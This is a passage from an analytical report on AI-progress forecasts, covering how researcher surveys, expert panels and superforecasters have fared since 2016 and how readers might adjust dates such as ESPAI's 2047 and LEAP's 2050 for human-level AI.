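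The averaging matters much more. Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 95%, a 30% and a 25% chance by 2047. Their mean is 50%, so 2047 is the median of the combined curve, although the middle respondent gives only 30%. The mean also changes little when doubters become more certain. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and cutting the 1% forecast to 0.1% lowers the average only to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 3.2% and 1.0%. He could not use that method on ESPAI, because many respondents' curves reach values that can't be told apart from 0% or 100%, and these far outweigh everyone else's.

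His preferred analysis pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and takes the median respondent's probability in each year. The table compares it with the original method.

| Answers and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

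(His recalculated FAOL date is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski's 2073 is a defensible reading of the same survey that gave 2047, but not a correction of it. He has only moderate confidence that pooling the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. A reader who starts from 2073 and moves it seven years earlier because of the news ends up at 2066, 19 years later than one who starts from 2047 and ignores the news.

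The sensible baseline is the answer to the survey question that matches the decision at hand, chosen before thinking about the news. Otherwise the choice becomes a second, hidden adjustment. Adamczewski also advises against quoting the median alone, and suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates. Respondents disagreed widely. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

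Some readers adjust the date because they think the survey's respondents are unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists among the limits of expert surveys that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would be a reason to move the date later. In ESPAI, the one substantial difference in response rates that bears on the HLMI date is a reason to move it earlier. According to AI Impacts, people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. A reader who guesses the direction of the bias without measuring it is as likely to make the date less accurate as more accurate.

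### The condition in LEAP's 2050

The eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in spring 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than HLMI. Besides the limit on cost, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same post describes AGI as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a harder test.

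Some forecasts give a date without defining the event. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, points out that the last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026* is only "AGI 2027". Nobody can adjust that forecast sensibly, because nobody can tell which news bears on it.

LEAP's 2050 applies only if AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. To get a date that is comparable with ESPAI's, the reader has to remove the "if":

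- An even chance overall means P(AGI by t) = 0.5.
- That probability is 0.8 × P(AGI by t, given that it comes before 2100).
- The conditional probability therefore has to be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%.

The experts gave the condition an 80% chance, so their unconditional median is the year their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. That forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which puts the unconditional median near 2057. Multiplying the conditional forecast by 80% also gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the condition an 80% chance too, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than their conditional one.

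The two surveys are therefore further apart than the dates 2047 and 2050 make them look. ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while a straight line between LEAP's published dates gives AGI a chance of roughly 35% by that year.

The figure of 2057 is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of two separate sets of answers. Suppose one panelist gives AGI a 95% chance of coming before 2100 and expects it, if it comes, in 2050. A second says 80% and 2070, and a third says 50% and 2040. The medians are again 80% and 2050. But the first panelist's probability of AGI reaches 50% just after 2050, the second's some time after 2070, and the third's only in 2100, so the median date is after 2070. Only the individual answers would show how far the real panel is from this case.

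### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP's panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. No official body will announce AGI, so a vote gives the organizers something they can check. But the forecast date then includes the time people need to reach agreement after AGI arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050.

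A different LEAP question that relied on future votes caused a dispute in November 2025. The organizers had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

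Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster writes down 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will pick the slow scenario. Bouchard compared it to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so anyone who thinks an eruption is more likely than not should answer about 100%, and readers can't tell from that answer how likely the forecaster thinks an eruption is.

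Connacher Murphy, a LEAP report co-author, defended the design. Asking people to predict the panel's verdict lets the organizers reward good answers, and Murphy argued that the result can still be read as the probability that reality best matches a scenario. By early December, however, the institute had changed its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

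Murphy's interpretation works in a special case, where a forecaster sees a 23% chance that progress will be so plainly rapid that every panelist agrees, and otherwise expects no votes for that scenario. The forecaster's expected vote share is then 23%. Another forecaster may be certain that 2030 will look ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid anyway. Both can answer 23%, but only the first thinks there is a real chance of a world transformed by 2030. Bouchard was therefore right that the probability can't be recovered from the published average.

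Corrections of this kind spread slowly. In a December blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Someone who raises that figure to 35% after a good year for AI is adjusting a number that was never a probability. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids this problem because experts give the probability of a majority directly, but the date still depends on the panel's future opinion.

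### What respondents already knew

A survey's publication date may be a poor guide to what its respondents knew. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is an extreme case. Its median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. A preprint server lists the paper under August 2025, so it can look like new support for the 2047 estimate, but the experts answered in 2012 and 2013, about ten years before ChatGPT.

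The ESPAI results are easy to misdate. Grace and colleagues collected the 2023 answers in October of that year, released a preprint in January 2024 and published the journal version in October 2025. A reader who goes by the journal's date will assume the respondents had seen two more years of news than they had, and will adjust too little.

The fourth wave has the longest delay between fieldwork and publication. AI Impacts still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the overview came out about 21 months after the fieldwork, in the same month that an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem. None of the respondents had seen that result or others like it, so the phrase "sooner than we thought" in the overview's title does not reflect their reaction to them. Todd found that, in the 18 months to October 2026, AI progressed faster than almost everyone had forecast, and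 the respondents answered before that period too.

The table lists some of what was public when people answered each survey, and some of what came later.

| Survey | Answers collected | Already public | Came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4, two widely signed open letters on AI risk | An AI's silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2024) |
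| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | The Olympiad result | The Millennium Prize solution (September 2026) |
| LEAP wave 8 | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Everything up to April 2026 | The Millennium Prize solution |

The respondents had also expected some of the later news. In 2023 they already gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028, so a system that does this on schedule is no reason to move the HLMI date earlier.

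News can also arrive while a survey is open. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened, and on May 8, three days before the wave closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of an Anthropic model. Only some panelists could have known this when they answered. The median expert already expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, so the timing of the jump was more surprising than its size. A reader who moves LEAP's AGI date because of this result would be counting at least part of it twice.

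Switching to a newer baseline also risks counting an event twice. Someone who moved the 2023 survey's date earlier because of the Olympiad result has to drop that adjustment when switching to the 2024 survey, whose respondents already knew the result. So it helps to write down which events each adjustment accounts for.

Other people's forecasts can already reflect the same news. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Largely because of that estimate, the forecasters now expect that in 2027 there will probably be AI systems that a company would rather have than a team of the best human researchers. That event is not HLMI, so their date can't simply replace the survey's 2047. A reader who moves the survey date for METR's estimate, and again because these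 forecasters moved theirs, counts the same evidence twice.

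## How the AI researcher surveys' past forecasts turned out

The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is ten years old, and many of its forecast dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the dates that researchers gave in May and June 2016 for 32 milestones, from winning the World Series of Poker to proving publishable theorems. At least 24 people answered for each milestone. Researchers can now check how accurate these forecasts have been, and whether adjusting them in 2016 would have made them more accurate.

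### The 2016 milestones in 2023

In a blog post for the research group Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February of that year, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The researchers' answers implied about 9.

The survey's test for a milestone was whether a lab could do the task within a year, which nobody can observe directly. Levermore therefore counted a milestone as met if an AI system had publicly done it by February 2023, and compared the results with the researchers' forecasts for February 2022, 5.5 years after the survey. A task that a lab could have done but never attempted counted as unmet.

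For each milestone, he took the median researcher's 10%, 50% and 90% dates. He scored the forecast at the probability for the latest date that had passed, ignoring the time elapsed since then. For writing simple Python programs, the dates were 3, 10 and 20 years out, so the implied chance after 5.5 years was about a quarter, but he scored the forecast as 10%. He also used 10% when the earliest date had not yet passed.

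The resulting Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Levermore calls this fairly good, but a cruder forecast would have done almost as well. Expecting about 9 of 32 milestones to happen implies an average chance of 29%, and assigning that chance to every milestone would have scored 0.22. The researchers were about right on how many milestones would happen but showed little skill at predicting which ones.

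Levermore was more generous on that point. He shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, and the shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled only once, and shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks, so shuffled forecasts are easier to beat than a flat forecast of 29%.

Levermore's verdicts are open to dispute too, and he reversed two of them after readers objected. The Python milestone assumes the system is given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. A language model trained on public code has seen thousands of sorting programs, so a strict judge would call that milestone unmet. In the other direction, Levermore decided three months after ChatGPT's release that AI couldn't yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, but several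 readers thought it could.

The score also covers only half of the answers. Levermore left out the researchers who had given probabilities for fixed years, because the earliest of those years, 2026, had not arrived. These researchers often expected a longer wait than the others, as they did for the HLMI date.

### Moving every date at once

Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored if they had expected every milestone earlier or later than they did. This in effect tests the simplest informal adjustment, in which a reader decides that the experts are too cautious or too excited and moves every forecast by the same factor.

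| Change to every wait | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

On these figures, shortening every predicted wait by a third in 2016 would have made the forecasts less accurate, as would lengthening every wait by half. Levermore concluded that people should trust the survey's unresolved dates slightly more and be slower to trust estimates that differ from those dates by more than a factor of 1.5.

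The rounding rule distorts this comparison. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the 50% date was 10 years away. Dividing that wait by 1.5 gives 6.7 years, which is still more than 5.5, so the rule leaves the forecast at 10%. Six of the ten milestones that Levermore counted as met were among these 15. A reader who had rightly moved those six earlier by this factor would have scored no better on them.

Drawing straight lines between the dates removes the problem. The chance then rises steadily from zero to 10% at the first date, 50% at the second and 90% at the third, and stays at 90% after that. The table applies this method to Levermore's dates and verdicts, and separates the ten milestones that involve playing games or controlling robots from the rest.

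| Milestones | Number | Expected by the researchers | Met | Score, original dates | Score, waits 1.5 times shorter | Score, waits 1.5 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| All others | 22 | 5.1 | 9 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Total | 32 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The original dates still do best overall, but only just. (Levermore's 0.29 for shorter waits seems too high in any case, since his own rounding rule gives about 0.25 when applied to the table in his post.)

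Two errors nearly cancelled in the total. AI had met fewer of the games and robotics milestones than the researchers expected, and nearly twice as many of the others, which mostly involve language, speech, images and code. Levermore noticed the same pattern. Shortening every predicted wait would have slightly improved the forecasts for language and code but doubled the error for games and robotics. Lengthening every wait would have done the reverse.

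A selective adjustment would have done much better than either. Multiplying the waits by 1.5 for games and robots, and dividing them by 1.5 for everything else, gives a score of 0.16, against 0.22 for the original dates. But this grouping comes from knowing the results, and a reader in 2016 would have had to guess which fields belonged in which group.

Adjusting the forecasts for the news of the time would not have helped. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey opened, and someone impressed by this would naturally have moved the game milestones earlier. But the researchers already expected AI to win at StarCraft in about 5 years and at Angry Birds in about 4, and Levermore judged that neither had happened by 2023.

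I would not put too much weight on the failure of AI at Angry Birds, though.

Labs may have had no reason to try this, or to try StarCraft or learning Atari games in 20 minutes. If a judge counted all three as feasible, the original dates and the shorter waits would tie at 0.19, so the case against moving everything earlier depends on a few debatable judgments about games.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. The 2019 respondents expected AI to reach many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Going by the 2023 verdicts, this shift made the forecasts more accurate for language and code but less accurate for games and robots.

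### Mathematics

The biggest errors to come to light since 2023 are in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to take 50 years, until 2066, to prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 35 years, until 2051, to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates. These were the two longest forecasts on the survey's list of tasks.

Later surveys forecast a shorter wait but were still far off. Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by around 2045, 22 years after the survey. For solving an open problem like those of the Millennium Prize, the 50% date was around 2050 in that survey. Todd reports a date of 2054 for December 2024, so the forecast moved later despite fourteen more months of progress.

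On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a solution can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found a singularity in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

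Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Putnam milestone has therefore very probably been met, about 25 years early, because the contest's questions have known solutions and are far easier than a Millennium problem. The theorem milestone is less clear because it requires a system to prove publishable theorems routinely and on its own, and also to come up with the theorems. OpenAI's agents were working on a question that people had posed long before.

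One early success can't prove a probability wrong, but researchers estimated in December 2024 that the wait would be about 29 years, and it was 21 months. A miss that large has at least three possible explanations, which have different consequences for other forecasts.

One possible explanation for the miss is that AI researchers are not specialists in fluid dynamics. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy behind the proof. By 2023 they had shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can develop singularities if an irregular outside force acts on the fluid. The Millennium problem requires a smooth force, so the remaining step was to find one that worked. Someone who followed the field might have guessed that the problem was closer to being solved than its reputation suggested. If this was the main cause, the miss has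 little bearing on other AI forecasts.

The wording of the question may also have misled people. Solving any one long-standing problem was enough, so a respondent who pictured a particular famous problem would have given too late a date, because the easiest of many problems is usually solved well before a typical one. Other milestones on the list, such as folding laundry, don't involve a choice among many problems.

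Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%. He attributes his miss to expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Because this mistake about AI isn't specific to mathematics, anyone who made it has probably also given dates that are too late for other kinds of research.

### Dates for tasks already done

The surveys have also produced future dates for tasks AI could arguably already do. In 2023, AI Impacts asked again about all of the 2016 tasks, whether or not the organizers thought AI had achieved them.

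In the 2022 survey, the median researcher expected AI to be able to answer open-ended factual questions in about three years. Levermore judged that AI had publicly done this by February 2023, and that it was therefore feasible before the survey began. Other readers pointed out that within months of the survey, ChatGPT could do tasks that researchers had predicted were five years away. They suspected that the researchers had not kept up with progress outside their own specialties.

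The form of the question explains part of this. Asking how many years a task will take implies that it hasn't been done yet. A respondent who thinks it has can only answer zero, and the combined curve also starts at the present, so every later answer pulls the combined date into the future. The milestones are also demanding. The one for factual questions requires an AI to answer better than an expert on the topic who has internet access, and a careful respondent in 2022 could reasonably have said that no system did.

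Correcting this kind of mistake is the safest adjustment to a milestone forecast. If a task has plainly been done, its probability is 100%, so the correction can't overshoot. Moving the HLMI date on the same grounds is less safe because the task and HLMI forecasts are only loosely connected. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year, while the HLMI date moved by 13 years. The researchers' forecasts for the listed tasks were therefore not the main reason they changed their minds about HLMI. Levermore also warns that accuracy on near-term milestones may be a poor guide to accuracy on distant ones.

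### One factor for every field

The mathematics results show that one correction factor can fit badly across different tasks. The survey forecast a 50-year wait for AI to prove publishable theorems, but AI started proving them after about ten, so a reader in 2016 would have had to divide the forecast by about five. Dividing every forecast on the list by five would have meant predicting that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee by mid-2017. Levermore found that they still couldn't in 2023.

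The physical milestones are hard to judge from demonstrations. A laundry robot has to fold as fast as the median store employee, so a video of one folding a shirt isn't enough. The other two milestones require a robot that can assemble any LEGO set without specialized hardware and a two-legged robot that can beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets. The median researcher in 2016 expected laundry in late 2021 and the other two in 2026. If robots met all three at the end of 2026, laundry would be five years late and the others roughly on time, whereas the mathematics milestones were decades early.

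So the record doesn't support a uniform shift in either direction. Up to 2023, AI was ahead of the forecasts in language and code and behind them in games and robotics. Since then the errors have grown in mathematics, and Todd finds that recent forecasts of coding benchmarks and AI company revenue were also too low. These all concern work that AI does on a computer, or the sale of that work. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

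The 2023 list has open forecasts on both sides of this divide. Researchers gave AI an even chance of researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, around 2042, and of installing the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, around 2040. Someone adjusting those dates in late 2026 has good grounds to move the paper forecast much earlier, but the mathematics results are no reason to move the wiring forecast.

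## How expert panels and superforecasters did on AI questions from 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several projects have put the same AI questions to AI researchers and superforecasters, and some of those questions now have answers. The researchers usually know more about AI but may lack the superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

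| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

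Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Raising both groups' probabilities for these outcomes in 2022 would have improved all four forecasts.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate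 technology. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress, on the theory that people underestimate new technology, would have made the climate forecasts worse.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI, so a good short-run record doesn't help much in deciding whose long-run forecast to trust.

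Contests run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters predicted in mid-2021 that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score fell far into the upper tail of their distributions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were about right. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th.

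### LEAP forecasts that AI has already overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began three years after the XPT. It has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the median expert's forecasts on four measures and what has happened since.

| Measure | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers) | 31% by end of 2025, 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 41% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
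| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard set (difficult programming problems) | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (METR's measure of the longest software task AI can usually complete) | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026, without official recognition yet |

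The forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports that AI reached 94%, more than four years before that date. Superforecasters gave much the same forecasts as experts, and the public expected a score of only 50% by 2030.

The programming forecasts were overtaken even faster. The panel answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The miss is smaller than it looks because, as a reader commenting on the post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The best models at the time of the survey had solved one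 problem each, though not the same one, and together they had solved three. Scores on a benchmark this small move in large jumps, so one good model can reach a level that forecasters expected to take five years.

The median superforecaster expected the time horizon to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours. METR's May figure was already above the public's forecast. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

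Headlines are a poor basis for adjusting forecasts on the Millennium Prize question, because LEAP will resolve it on reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. The institute's rules require that at least two years pass after a solution appears in print and that mathematicians generally accept it. The median forecasts therefore reflect doubts about both AI and the institute's speed.

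In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he put the chance at 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the typical panelist's forecasts. Since the solution to the Navier-Stokes problem came out in September 2026, the 2027 question will very probably resolve "no". A reader who responded to the news by raising the 2027 forecast from 10% to 90% would have made it much worse. Raising the 2030 forecast makes more sense, but 100% would be too high because the only Millennium Prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution.

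### People who expected human-level AI by 2030

AI Digest recruited a very different group for its survey through X and a newsletter. Most of the 421 participants had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years. They forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results with the survey's organizers and the AI Futures Project.

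| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems in Python) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
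| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model came out during the survey and raised some of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's to 24%.)

The AI Digest group did well on benchmarks, with errors in both directions. Adding 10 points to each of its four percentage-score forecasts would have cut the average miss from 10.1 points to 9.8, helping on Cybench and OSWorld and hurting on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, would have fallen by about a fifth. An upward shift would have helped the LEAP experts' forecasts for the end of 2025 more. They answered about half a year later than the AI Digest group,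 closer to the deadline, and still put FrontierMath nearly 10 points too low.

Within the AI Digest group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that two people may expect the same benchmark scores but give different HLMI dates because they disagree about how much those scores reveal about human-level AI.

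Revenue was the group's largest miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many participants who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct total, but it grew 4.8-fold. The ranges that participants gave with 80% confidence contained the result 70% to 87% of the time for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

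Later revenue forecasts have also been too low. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI company leaders have mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd finds that what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Someone who starts from a company leader's date should move it later, while someone who starts from a panel's forecast of AI benchmarks or revenue should usually expect faster progress.

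### Trend extrapolation as a rival to judgment

Trend extrapolation continues a measured trend at its current rate. It takes a few minutes and needs no expertise, so a personal adjustment should at least be able to beat it.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the typical participant was less accurate than both a rule that continued the current trend and a rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. Both rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about AI, where predicting no change would have been very inaccurate.

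More direct evidence comes from panels that forecast AI progress below an already measured trend. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of growth in spending on AI training with Epoch's estimates. Epoch put the growth at 34% to 91% a year, superforecasters at 6% to 11% and experts at 6% to 20%. Epoch AI thinks people underestimated Cybench in the AI Digest survey partly because they did not extrapolate the existing scores. They argued that the tasks were hard, without working out what score that implied.

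The time horizon allows a worked comparison. In 2025 a LEAP panelist read METR's data as showing growth of four to ten times a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate probably lay in that range. When the 2026 survey opened on April 20, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours and 0.7 years remained. If the 80% time horizon grows at the same rate, the forecast for the end of the year is:

- at four times a year, 1.5 × 4^0.7, or about 4 hours;
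- at ten times a year, 1.5 × 10^0.7, or about 7.5 hours.

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours implies growth of only about 3.2 times a year. Even at that rate, AI would reach 8 hours around January 2027, starting from the 3.1 hours that METR published in May 2026. The panel expected this much later, with Forecasting Research Institute figures putting the median date at 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

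A percentage score can't keep growing by a constant factor, because it stops at 100%. One solution is to extrapolate the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved. The best FrontierMath score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, so the odds grew about 37% a month, from 0.010 to 0.235. The table continues that trend and compares it with the median expert's forecast from the summer of 2025. The expert figure for September 2026 is interpolated linearly between the forecasts for the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

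| Date | Trend extrapolation | Median expert | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 77% | 31% | 41% |
| September 2026 | 98% | 40% | 94% |

The experts were much closer than the trend at first, but the trend was much closer nine months later. This trend rests on two points, and a score of 1% means only a handful of correct answers, so a slightly different starting score would have changed the result for 2025 a lot. The choice of curve also matters. Some panelists thought the score would rise faster as it approached 50%, while others thought the fastest part of the S-shaped curve was already over.

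Forecasters who extrapolate must still judge which trend will continue. Todd writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or revert to the older, slower rate, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. He had also underestimated how much a benchmark score rises under a steady trend, since going from 10% to 20% is the same proportional step as going from 2% to 4%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. Extrapolation can also give forecasts that are too low, as revenue grew faster than both the survey participants' forecasts and their extrapolations.

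Asking an AI model for a forecast may soon be another easy check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. This result does not establish how well the models forecast AI progress in particular.

### Questions that resolve early

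Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. They can resolve "yes" as soon as it happens, but "no" only after the date has passed. The first questions to resolve are therefore mostly about things that happened quickly, so a record based on them makes forecasters look too cautious.

Suppose forecasters in 2025 give each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and ten of them will happen by then. By the end of 2026, two have happened, so two questions have resolved "yes" and the other 18 are still open. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that every event given a 50% chance happened, and may move the remaining forecasts earlier, which would make accurate forecasts worse.

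This bias could affect the XPT's Olympiad result, because participants forecast the year of AI's first gold medal, and the question would have stayed open longer if the medal had come later. If that question is excluded, the average probability on the remaining three outcomes is 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, so the conclusion still holds. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, because all its questions were about the end of 2025.

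LEAP's record needs more care because a 2030 forecast that was too low can already be shown wrong in 2026, while one that was too high can't be yet. Comparing forecasts and results at the same date is fairer. On FrontierMath, that comparison gives a miss of 10 points at the end of 2025 and 54 points in September 2026, so early resolution can't explain the later miss. But FrontierMath is also one of the measures people talk about because it moved so fast, so its misses may not be typical.

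LEAP's longer-term questions are still open, so it is too early to know whether the forecasts are too high. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, up from about 0.3% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 2% and 8%. Experts also expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 5% of the sales of newly approved US drugs by 2030.

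## Do people react too much or too little to striking AI results?

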